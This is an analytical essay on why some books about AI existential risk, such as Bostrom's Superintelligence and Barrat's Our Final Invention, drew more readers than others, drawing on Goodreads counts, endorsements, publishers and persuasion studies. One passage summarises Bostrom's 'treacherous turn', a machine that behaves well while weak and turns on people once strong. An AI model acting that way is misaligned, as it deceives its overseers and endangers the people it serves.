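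The best-liked books also did not have the most readers. Of the five lesser-known books, Ford's has the highest average rating, while Barrat's *Our Final Invention* has the lowest average but by far the most ratings. Ford's is a 554-page volume of interviews with AI researchers, and people who choose it probably have a good idea of what to expect. A book that reaches a wider public also reaches people who were unlikely to enjoy it, such as the Goodreads reviewer who thought Barrat's book should have been a 25-page essay.

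### What the ratios can show

*Superintelligence* has 5.4 times as many ratings as *Our Final Invention*. The ratio differs for other counts taken from the same two pages on the same day.

| Goodreads count | *Superintelligence* | *Our Final Invention* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reviews | 1,996 | 479 | 4.2 |
| Ratings | 21,107 | 3,927 | 5.4 |
| People who want to read it | 78,908 | 13,468 | 5.9 |
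| People currently reading it | 8,115 | 855 | 9.5 |

Most of the 8,115 people "currently reading" *Superintelligence* have probably given up, since Goodreads leaves a book in that category until the user moves it. Brian Clegg, a science writer who reviewed the book there, thought the first handful of chapters suited everyone but the rest read more like a textbook. For every 100 ratings, *Superintelligence* has 38 people listed as currently reading it, and Barrat's *Our Final Invention* has 22. Ford's book has 71 and Brockman's has 55, perhaps because people read parts of collections without finishing them. Ratings may therefore miss a larger share of Ford's and Brockman's readers than of Barrat's.

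Which book comes first can also depend on the measure. *Life 3.0* has about 30 per cent more ratings than *Superintelligence*, but fewer people (70,862) have said they want to read it. Many people seem to feel they ought to read *Superintelligence*.

To convert these ratios into ratios of sales, we would need to know what share of each book's buyers leave a rating. If Barrat's buyers were twice as likely to leave one as Bostrom's, *Superintelligence* would have sold nearly 11 copies for each copy of *Our Final Invention*. If they were half as likely, it would have sold fewer than three. Library borrowers also complicate the conversion because they can rate a book without buying it.

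We can still be fairly confident that *Superintelligence* outsold *Our Final Invention*. This would be wrong only if Barrat's buyers were less than a fifth as likely as Bostrom's to rate the book, and nothing about the two readerships suggests so large a difference. We can be much less confident that *Human Compatible* outsold it, because *Our Final Invention* would have sold more if Barrat's buyers were just over a fifth less likely than Russell's to leave a rating. The differences between the four books at the bottom of the table are also too small to show which of them sold best.

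Goodreads users read a lot, mostly in English, and like to record what they read, so the site probably undercounts casual readers who bought one AI book and never rated it. Some users also rate several of these books. One prolific reviewer wrote about *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*, so adding up the ratings would count him three times.

### Counting readers of a free book

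These methods can fail badly for the MIRI ebooks. Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* had six ratings on Apple Books in April 2026, but that doesn't mean it had a hundredth of Shanahan's readers. Apple's ratings come only from people who used that shop and chose to leave one, and Apple charges $2.99 for a book that MIRI offered for whatever people wanted to pay.

Even a complete sales record would not show how many people read MIRI's books. It might leave out people who paid nothing, and revenue would be a poor guide to the number of copies because one person could pay $20 and the next nothing. Armstrong's licence also allowed copying, so a lecturer could send the book to 30 students and MIRI might see one download or none.

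A download count would be better, but it could be wrong in either direction. A supporter who downloaded all three file formats to see which worked best might be counted three times. People also probably leave more free downloads unread than books they have paid for. Visits to the free web version are no better a guide, since one might last an hour or a few seconds. The same problems apply to Muehlhauser's ebook. Neither ebook can be ranked reliably, and either could have thousands of readers even with zero sales.

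### Readers and influence

A book with few readers can still matter if it changes what some of them do. Charlotte Dungan, who worked with a group writing American national guidelines for teaching AI in schools, received an advance copy of *Possible Minds* because of that work. In her Goodreads review, she recommended it above other books for a broad, humanistic view of AI. Through the guidelines, the book could have influenced pupils who never read it, but she does not mention any such effect in her review.

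A teacher with an engineering background reviewed *Our Final Invention* after a post on the blog Wait But Why brought the dangers of AI into focus for him. He planned to read one pessimistic book, one optimistic book and one neutral one, and chose Barrat's as the pessimistic one. It didn't persuade him, partly because Barrat often attributed human fears to machines after warning readers not to, but he still discussed superintelligence with his class. Goodreads counts him as one reader, although a whole class heard the argument. If a survey asked what first interested him in AI risk, he would presumably name the blog.

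*Superintelligence* affected its readers in very different ways, which a count of readers doesn't show. The reviewer who wrote about all three of the better-known books worked in AI, but said Bostrom had shown him dangers he had not fully appreciated. A software engineer with some machine learning experience read it to find out why intelligent people feared a sudden takeover, and finished it with the question "largely unanswered".

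Chivers's book seems to have attracted many readers who already knew the rationalist community. One wrote that it contained nothing new and "didn't make me update my beliefs at all", while another was surprised by how much of the community's early history she had not known.

These reviewers chose to write in public, so they are not a fair sample of readers. A better test of influence would be to ask people who work in AI safety what first drew them to the subject. Researchers would then have to account for how many people read each book. Suppose 100 people named *Superintelligence* and 25 named *Our Final Invention*. *Superintelligence* would have brought in four times as many people. But it would have brought in only 4.7 people for every thousand Goodreads ratings, compared with 6.4 for *Our Final Invention*, so *Our Final Invention* might have been more persuasive per reader.

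Such a survey would still miss people who read one of these books and decided not to worry. It would also depend on memory, and someone who read Barrat in 2014 and Bostrom in 2015 might remember only the more famous author. Asking people which books they read before becoming interested, as well as which one persuaded them, would help separate a book's influence from its fame.

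## Explaining readership by author, publisher, endorsement and timing

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more than five times as many Goodreads ratings as Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, although it came out only nine months later and made a similar case. Bostrom's may be the better book, but most people buy a book before reading it, so they have to rely on things such as who wrote it, whether a shop displays it on a table, and who has praised it.

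### Authors, publishers and reviewers

Most readers can't judge an argument about superintelligence for themselves, but they can see whether the author looks qualified. Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher with his own research institute, while Barrat made documentaries. An author's following also helps, because people who read a writer's blog may buy the book in its first week.

A large publisher has sales staff who persuade shops to stock a book and publicists who get it reviewed. In *Success in books*, Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues (2019) tried to predict sales before publication and found that the publishing house strongly influenced the prediction in every genre. An author's earlier sales were highly important for thrillers and mysteries, while the author's visibility mattered more for literary fiction and religion. Big publishers also outbid small ones for books that look likely to sell,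 so the finding about publishing houses doesn't prove that big publishers create sales.

Publicity is easier to study because it happens on a particular date. *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity* (Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen, 2010) compared the sales of each of 244 hardback fiction titles before and just after a full-length review in *The New York Times*. A comparison with unreviewed books would have partly reflected the newspaper's tendency to review books that would have sold anyway.

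Berger and colleagues classified reviews by picking out the sentences that gave an opinion, shuffling them and scoring each one alone. A review counted as negative if fewer than half of its opinions were favourable. Positive reviews raised sales by 32 to 52 per cent, whoever the author was. Negative reviews cut sales by 15 per cent for authors with at least ten earlier books, but raised them by 45 per cent for authors with no more than one. Berger and colleagues argue that a bad review makes people aware of an unknown writer's book, and that people may later remember the title without remembering that the review was bad.

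The median book in that sample sold about 368 copies a week, so a 45 per cent rise would mean about 170 more copies. One boost of that size could not produce a fivefold gap in readership unless the extra readers brought in others. But large gaps are normal, even among books that a leading newspaper has reviewed in full. In this sample, a book at the ninetieth percentile sold 73 times as many copies a week as one at the tenth.

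Timing matters because most books sell best when they are new. Sales fell over the first three months for more than 85 per cent of the books that Berger and colleagues followed. *Success in Books* (Yucesoy, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that sales of bestsellers rise and fall with the seasons. Of the more than 3 million books that come out each year, fewer than 500 reach the *New York Times* bestseller lists, and only a handful of authors stay on the lists for more than a few weeks.

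Yucesoy and colleagues also found that bestsellers' sales follow a common pattern over time, regular enough for a statistical model to predict a book's lifetime sales from its early sales. But *What makes a bestseller* (2018), a press release about the study, warns that the model cannot account for awards, film adaptations or celebrity endorsements. Such events are rare for books in general, but several of the books about AI risk had famous admirers.

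Price and format could also matter, since a cheap paperback asks less of a curious reader than a $28 hardback does.

### Success that feeds on itself

People also choose books because other people have chosen them. If they do this enough, a small early lead could grow into a large one, and the most popular book might be ahead mostly because of luck. Nobody can test this by watching the book trade, because each book comes out only once.

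Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around the difficulty by running the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could play a song, rate it and download it for free. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experimenters randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

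Downloads by visitors who couldn't see the counts measured each song's quality, meaning its appeal to that audience. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among those visitors. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, Salganik and colleagues listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. This made downloads more unequal and hits harder to predict.

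A book costs money and takes days to read, unlike a free song that lasts a few minutes. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics add to it. They also pointed out that once a song has become a hit, its success looks predictable because so many people agree about it. Anyone explaining the success of *Superintelligence* in 2026 could likewise mistake it for something that was bound to happen.

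A simple model illustrates how much luck could affect readership. Suppose two equally good books start with one reader each, and each new reader picks a book with a probability equal to its share of the readers so far. A book with three of the first four readers, for example, has a 75 per cent chance of getting the fifth. After many readers, each book's share settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. About 31 per cent of the time, one book ends up with at least 5.4 times as many readers as the other.

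If each book instead starts with ten readers who chose for themselves, a gap that large appears only about once in 2,500 runs. Luck with individual readers therefore matters mainly at the start. Once a book has thousands of buyers, it takes a larger chance event to make a difference, such as a celebrity with millions of followers happening to read it.

### What Elon Musk said

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended both books on Twitter on 3 August 2014. *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is ‘potentially more dangerous than nukes’* (2014) reproduces the tweets. He called *Superintelligence* "worth reading" and said that people needed to be very careful with AI, which he described as "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another tweet he called *Our Final Invention* "also worth reading". Scripps News' *Why Elon Musk Is Comparing Artificial Intelligence To Nukes* dates the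 first tweet to Saturday, 2 August, probably because of a difference in time zones.

The same man praised both books in almost the same words, apparently within a day, so his approval alone cannot explain why one had so many more readers.

But the tweet about Bostrom got more attention. It contained the remark about nuclear weapons, which made the headlines, and people shared or liked it thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. The newspaper described Bostrom's book first and Barrat's more briefly. ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) presented the warning as Musk's response to reading *Superintelligence* and told viewers when they could buy the book. According to CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), a notice from a Cambridge research centre, some journalists looking for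 experts then named two centres working on such risks. These were CSER itself and Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Bostrom belonged to both.

The books had also been out for different lengths of time when Musk tweeted about them. *Superintelligence* had been out in Britain for a month and was due in American shops four weeks later, on 1 September. *Our Final Invention* had been out for ten months, by which time most books have stopped selling quickly. *Superintelligence* was 17th on *The New York Times*'s list of best-selling science books for August, before its official American release. That ranking is consistent with a large effect from Musk, although the book might have made the list without him.

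Barrat has long benefited from Musk's tweet about *Our Final Invention*. A publisher's blurb for the book claims that Musk named it "one of five books everyone should read about the future". The line probably comes from *Money* magazine's *5 Books About the Future That Tech Billionaire Elon Musk Swears By*, which compiled five titles from things Musk had said on different occasions. Musk did not choose the five himself, and in the tweet he said only that Barrat's book was worth reading.

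Exaggeration of this kind may still sell books. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 people, in which visitors saw false download counts that reversed the songs' order of popularity. The paper reports that for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

Musk later recommended *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*. *Elon's Recommended Reading* quotes him calling *Human Compatible* "worth reading" as well and adding that Russell is "great!" Of the eight books whose Goodreads ratings can be compared, the four he recommended have the most ratings. If he had picked four of the eight at random, the chance of that result would have been 1 in 70.

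He was more likely to hear of a book that people around him were already discussing, so popularity may have led to the praise. The most-rated of the four books he praised has seven times as many ratings as the least-rated. His praise may have helped all four get more ratings than the other books, but something else must account for most of the differences among the four.

### Barrat against Bostrom

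The publisher is a poor explanation for the difference in readership between these two books, because Barrat probably had the advantage. His publisher, Thomas Dunne Books, was part of St. Martin's Press, a large trade house, and had announced a big first printing. Bostrom's publisher, Oxford University Press, is also big and capable, but it is an academic press, and St. Martin's seemed better placed to sell the public a warning about dangerous AI.

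Bostrom's position at Oxford fits the result much better. It gave reporters a professor to call after Musk's tweets, and it probably made it easier for other prominent people to recommend him. In March 2015, Bill Gates said he would "highly recommend" the book when the head of Baidu interviewed him and Musk at a forum in China. World Economic Forum's *These are the 2 books we should all read to understand AI* (2016) reports that Gates named it again a year later, alongside Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

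The Future of Humanity Institute put endorsements from Gates and Musk at the top of its page about the book, along with one from Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher, who said that "every intelligent person should read it". Barrat's book had good reviews and an endorsement from Musk, but no comparable list of endorsers.

Comparing Barrat with Bostrom doesn't show which of Bostrom's advantages mattered. If Barrat had been the Oxford professor, Gates might have recommended him, and if Musk had tweeted in October 2013, Barrat might have had the headlines. The endorsements of *Superintelligence* were also not independent, since famous people in technology read and meet one another, and some may have copied others.

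### Books that hold something else fixed

Martin Ford's two best-known books had different publishers. Basic Books, which specialises in serious nonfiction for general readers, published *Rise of the Robots* in 2015, and it became a bestseller. Packt, which mostly publishes manuals for programmers, published *Architects of Intelligence* three years later. That book has fewer than 700 ratings, even though Ford was better known by then and it featured 23 prominent people.

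Ford's reputation was clearly not enough to win the second book a wide readership. The change of publisher may well have been a reason, which would agree with Wang and colleagues' findings. But *Rise of the Robots* makes a single argument about jobs, a subject that affects nearly everyone, while *Architects of Intelligence* is a long book of interviews. The comparison would be much more useful if Basic Books had also published the interviews.

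Penguin Press published Brockman's *Possible Minds* in February 2019, and Viking, which belongs to the same company, published Russell's *Human Compatible* that October. Russell also wrote an essay for *Possible Minds*. *Human Compatible* has about six times as many ratings, so a big publisher and a contribution from Russell were not enough to bring *Possible Minds* a similar number. Apart from Musk's recommendation, the main difference is that *Human Compatible* has a single author, while *Possible Minds* is a collection.

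Academic standing, a low price and good timing did not together win a large readership for Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity*. Like Bostrom, Shanahan was a professor with a respected university press. His book appeared a year after Musk had put the subject in the news, and it was the cheapest of the printed books. Yet it has about a seventh as many ratings as Barrat's much more expensive hardback. Shanahan lacked a famous admirer, or perhaps a message that such an admirer could fit into a tweet, since he declined to predict anything.

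### Two warnings on the same day

On 16 September 2025, St. Martin's Press published Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* and Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both books came from large trade publishers and warn that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the *New York Times* lists for hardcover nonfiction and for combined print and e-book nonfiction. Barrat's book is not known to have reached either list.

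This time the publisher and the date explain almost nothing. Barrat even had some advantages, including a widely read earlier book on the subject and a recommendation from Musk to print on the cover. But the people who read *Our Final Invention* in 2013 had no particular connection with one another, whereas Yudkowsky had been writing for the rationalist community for about twenty years, and many of its members regarded his book as part of a cause.

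A following like that is especially useful for getting onto a weekly list. The list dated 5 October was online by 25 September, nine days after the book's publication, so it must have counted sales from the first days. Ten thousand committed supporters can put a book on the list by all buying it at once, which would not happen if ten thousand strangers found it over two years. Reaching the list therefore shows that Yudkowsky and Soares had a strong start, but it is weaker evidence that their book will have more readers in the end.

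Newspapers also gave them far more space, though much of the coverage was hostile. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual and to the company of annoying students who had just tried magic mushrooms for the first time. Adam Becker called it "tendentious and rambling" in *The Atlantic*, and *New Scientist*'s reviewer thought the argument "fatally flawed". Gary Marcus, who had been mostly sympathetic to Barrat in 2013, wrote in *The Times Literary Supplement* that things were worrying but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". Even in *Asterisk*, a magazine from the neighbouring effective altruism movement, Clara Collier found the book less coherent than their earlier work.

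Other reviewers were impressed. *The Guardian* made it a book of the day, *The New Yorker* listed it among the best books of the year so far, and Tom Whipple of *The Times* found it compelling and hoped it was wrong. Steven Levy, in *Wired*, thought the scenarios too bizarre to be true but couldn't be sure.

Berger and colleagues would expect even the worst of these reviews to help if most newspaper readers had not heard of Yudkowsky and Soares. Their evidence comes from novels, though, and a bad review of an argument may put people off more than a bad review of a story. Still, the book made the lists in Marche's own newspaper after his attack appeared there three weeks before publication.

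The quality of the reviews probably doesn't explain the difference in readership between the two books. Publishers Weekly complained that Barrat's book contained little from people who disagree, and made nearly the same complaint about the other book. The *San Francisco Chronicle* reviewed them together. The difference was that more editors wanted a review of the other book, possibly because of Yudkowsky's reputation, its unusually blunt title, or the interest they saw from other editors.

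### Too many explanations for eight books

Price explains readership least well of the factors outside the text. A trade publisher with a strong sales force may help, but Bostrom reached a large readership without one, and Brockman had one and did not. An author's rank matters less than having people ready to promote the book, such as rationalists who buy it in the first week or billionaires who recommend it on Twitter. In every case here, praise from famous people goes with a large readership, but nobody can say how much of that readership came before the praise.

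These judgements are about a handful of books. Even if we reduce author, publisher, endorsement, timing and price to a yes or no for each book, there are 32 possible combinations, and eight books can cover at most a quarter of them. Most combinations have no example and the rest usually have one, so nobody can tell a rule from an accident. Salganik and colleagues needed eight worlds to see how much of a single song's success was luck, and we can observe the success of *Superintelligence* in only one.

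Existing sales figures could remove some of the uncertainty. BookScan, which supplied Berger and colleagues with their data, records American sales week by week and claims to cover at least 80 per cent of retail sales. Its figures for *Our Final Invention* in the summer of 2014 would be the best available test of Musk's influence. Barrat's book had been out for ten months and its sales had probably settled, so a jump in the week after 3 August would almost certainly be due to Musk. A similar jump for *Superintelligence* would be hard to separate from the effect of its American launch.

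## Explaining readership by what the books say and how

A famous admirer can get a book noticed, but its contents affect whether people finish and recommend it. The eight books with comparable Goodreads ratings differ in several ways that might affect readership.

| Book (most ratings first) | Easy for newcomers? | Outlook | Voices | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0* | Yes | Balanced | One | One theme among several |
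| *Superintelligence* | No | Alarmed | One | Long survey of ways to control a machine |
| *Human Compatible* | Yes | Alarmed but hopeful | One | Central to the book |
| *Our Final Invention* | Yes | Alarmed | One | About half a chapter |
| *Possible Minds* | Depends on the essay | Mixed | 25 | Several that conflict |
| *Architects of Intelligence* | Depends on the interview | Mixed | 23 | Several that conflict |
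| *The Technological Singularity* | Fairly | Balanced | One | Few |
| *The AI Does Not Hate You* | Yes | Balanced | One | Few |

The labels are rough, since Bostrom also describes good outcomes and the balanced books contain warnings.

Readers do not seem to need a book to offer a solution. Barrat's *Our Final Invention* has more than four times as many ratings as *Possible Minds*, which includes Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about what humans want, Dennett's proposal for licences, and several others. A solution could still help, since Russell's *Human Compatible* is built around one and has gained ratings faster than Barrat's book.

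### Ease of reading

Mountain Beltway's *Our Final Invention, by James Barrat* compares Barrat's book with Bostrom's. The reviewer thought Barrat's was "actually a better introduction" because most chapters read like magazine articles, describing the experts' personalities and the places where Barrat met them. Barrat also kept to the urgent problem of control, while Bostrom spent time on matters such as the rights of superintelligent minds.

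But the reviewer had read Bostrom first. People can't tell which of two books is easier until they have looked at both, so they often start with the one they have heard of. For anyone without time for a whole book, the reviewer suggested two blog posts by Tim Urban that take about half an hour to read. An easy introduction therefore also competes with free articles that serve much the same purpose.

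Chivers's book is clearer evidence against this explanation. McCluskey found its account of the risk well organised and written in "simple language that is suitable for a broad audience", yet it has the fewest ratings of the eight. *Superintelligence* is the hardest to read of the single-author books and has the second most ratings. Ease of reading is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large readership, though it may have helped *Life 3.0*.

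A hard book can also contain stories that are easy to repeat. Somebody who gave up on *Superintelligence* after three chapters can still describe the paperclip factory to a friend. One of the researchers interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books have "wonderful stories", which make the subject very easy to talk about, but added that this doesn't show where the greatest risk lies. Good stories aren't enough to make a book widely read, since the lesser-known books by Barrat and Chivers also have them, such as Barrat's Busy Child and Chivers's use of Mickey Mouse's broom.

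### Difficulty and new ideas

Perhaps the difficulty of Bostrom's book helped it by making the subject look serious. A sceptic who saw an Oxford philosopher work through the subject in dense detail might conclude that it was more than science fiction. It's impossible to tell from these eight books, because Bostrom's was both difficult and written by an Oxford philosopher, and either could have impressed people. The difficulty probably also put some readers off, since thousands of Goodreads users seem to have stopped partway.

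A stronger explanation is that Bostrom gave specialists ideas to use and respond to. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Berke reviewed his book, Barrat's and one by Kurzweil for a US Air Force journal. She thought Bostrom's book demanded more of the reader but supplied "necessary context and vocabulary", which let both sides address the same questions. One of his terms is the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Scholars who discuss that possibility have a reason to cite Bostrom. Barrat took the Busy Child's drives from Omohundro, so scholars who discuss those drives will probably cite Omohundro instead.

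Bostrom found readers even though, as Goertzel noted, Yudkowsky had already written about most of these ideas. Yudkowsky's writing was spread across hundreds of blog posts, while Bostrom put the ideas in one book from a university press. Popular writers then kept mentioning Bostrom to new readers. Ford put Bostrom's case to LeCun, Pinker attacked the paperclip story, and Chivers credited Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their online circle with making the idea of existential risk from AI mainstream.

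Suppose an introduction and a standard work each gain 1,000 readers in their first year, and the number of new readers then falls by a third each year for the introduction but only a tenth for the standard work. After twelve years, the introduction will have about 3,000 readers and the standard work about 7,200. That ratio of 2.4 is less than half the ratio between *Superintelligence* and *Our Final Invention* on Goodreads.

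New ideas are a good explanation of why interest in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lasted, but they cannot explain its fast start. The book was on a bestseller list within two months, before many lecturers could have assigned it. A book can also be widely read without new ideas, since *Life 3.0* has more ratings than *Superintelligence* although specialists argue with it less. The dates on Goodreads reviews could test whether new ideas kept interest going. If they did, a much larger share of Barrat's reviews than of Bostrom's should come from the first two years after publication.

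### Alarm and balance

Barrat, who said extinction was likely, has nearly seven times as many ratings as Shanahan, who declined to forecast. This is consistent with fear selling books, but Barrat also had a trade publisher and a tweet from Musk. *Life 3.0*, a balanced book, reached more readers than any of the alarming ones. Alarm is also not enough on its own, because Barrat's second book is even gloomier and is not known to have reached the *New York Times* lists.

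Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments that gave different texts to similar groups of people. Of the 10,800 participants, most were American and 1,500 were British. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

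The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up a point. Ratings on a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment rose by 0.31, but Hoes and Gilardi tested so many effects that this could easily be chance.

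They found no consistent sign that these headlines made people worry less about present harms, although *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such stories could still affect funding and regulation. Participants also thought present harms, including job losses, were more likely than existential ones. That may be one reason Ford's book about jobs had more readers than his book of interviews.

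Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study with larger effects. Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50, and each group read a news article or watched a video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. But the study had no control group, and people who have just seen a warning may give the answer they think the researchers want. Georgiadis also reported that an average of 40 per cent of participants became more aware of the risk, meaning they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time. That figure does not subtract participants who ranked AI lower, so inconsistent answers alone would put it above zero.

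A CNN video did unusually well in this study. According to a comment below the summary, the video is mostly an interview with James Barrat. If so, Barrat was very good at persuading people who were paid to watch him, but that may be weak evidence of how many would choose to read him.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, again on 50 people each.

| Item | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10 scale) |
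|---|---|---|
| *Time* article by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN item with Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC item with Gary Marcus | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* on AI "going rogue" | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | 4 | 0.9 |

The two *Time* articles offer the best comparison because they share a magazine and a subject. Yudkowsky demanded in his headline that people shut AI down, and his article moved estimates much further than the other one, but it did not raise concern more than the other did. The difference in estimates could be due to chance. If individual changes typically vary by 20 points, two equally persuasive articles would produce a gap of seven points or more about one time in twelve.

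Trusted outlets and longer articles tended to have larger effects on awareness. The result for length slightly favours books, but the participants were paid to finish the articles, and people browsing in a shop are less patient.

A text's subject may matter more than how the writer describes machines. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Another 97 people read excerpts about catastrophic risks and afterwards thought worse of AI's effect on society. But the evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about losing control of AI, which is Barrat's central fear.

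Vivid writing may make readers slightly more concerned about AI risk. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people read short stories about harm from AI. Stories about one victim raised concern a little more than stories built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Plain explanation can also raise concern. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52 per cent of people said a three-minute article on superintelligence had left them moderately or much more concerned.

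None of these experiments measured whether anyone would buy a book. The researchers chose the text and paid most of the participants to read it, whereas shoppers have to choose a book before it can persuade them. Alarm could still increase sales indirectly if worried readers recommend the books to friends, but testing that would require following readers for months.

People who choose to read about AI risk may need little persuading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Before the event, their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Only one attendee had never heard the argument before,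 and only 15 had heard just a little. The event did affect these newcomers, as nine of the 15 raised their estimate afterwards and none lowered it.

Newcomers to the subject were much more common when the earlier books appeared. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of surveyed Americans who named AI among three likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 34 per cent in the latest survey. Barrat was probably writing in 2013 for a public that had hardly considered the danger, so experiments on people who already know ChatGPT may not show how that public responded.

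### One argument or many voices

Ford's collection of interviews and Brockman's collection of essays came out within a year of single-author books by Chivers and Russell. Russell's *Human Compatible* has at least six times as many ratings as either collection, but Chivers's book has fewer than both, so having a single author does not guarantee a book more ratings than a collection.

Russell also argues for a single proposal, while Chivers describes a community, examines its beliefs and reaches a moderate conclusion. A single thesis may have helped Russell, Bostrom and Barrat, whose books people can sum up in a sentence. But *Life 3.0*, which covers many possible futures, was widely read without one.

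Reviewers generally liked the disagreements in the two collections, but disagreements are hard to sum up. *Possible Minds* is harder to recommend briefly than *Human Compatible* because a reviewer has to choose a contributor or explain why 25 people disagree, rather than tell readers what Russell thinks they should do.

The two collections' low rating counts are weak evidence that collections attract fewer readers. If the number of ratings were unrelated to format, both collections would still rank in the lower half of the eight books about one time in five.

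### Two titles for one book

Chivers published his hardback in June 2019 as *The AI Does Not Hate You*, a title that means little to anyone who doesn't know Yudkowsky's line about atoms. The paperback title, *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, plays on Douglas Adams's comic novel, and the publisher replaced a subtitle about "the Race to Save the World" with one about "the Geeks Who Are Trying to Save Humanity's Future". The earlier blurb, as copied by a library, first describes the book as being about AI and AI risk. Hachette leaves that sentence out of the paperback's description and describes the book as being about a community.

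The publisher presumably hoped that a title with a joke and some interesting people would attract more buyers than one offering a reassurance about AI. Comparing sales before and after the change would not show whether the publisher was right, because the paperback was also £6 cheaper and came out a year and a half later. Ebook sales would be misleading too, because Amazon at first sold the Kindle edition only to customers with British or European accounts, according to a LessWrong *Discussion Thread*, and a German bookseller now lists Hachette's 2019 ebook under the new title. The ratings do show that neither title won a large readership.

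Experiments on headlines are more relevant to book titles than experiments on beliefs are, because they measure what people choose to open. *Negativity drives online news consumption* analysed headlines from Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, and *Manufacturing Pessimism* reports that adding negative words to headlines increases clicks whatever the story is about. This suggests that a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could attract attention by itself. But clicking on a headline is free, unlike buying a book, and *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* did very well with unthreatening titles.

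A publisher could test two titles before printing by advertising the book online and showing each title to a random half of viewers. If 2 per cent clicked on one and 2.5 per cent on the other, about 14,000 viewers per title would usually be enough to detect the difference. Counting orders as well as clicks would show whether the title that drew more clicks also sold more books.
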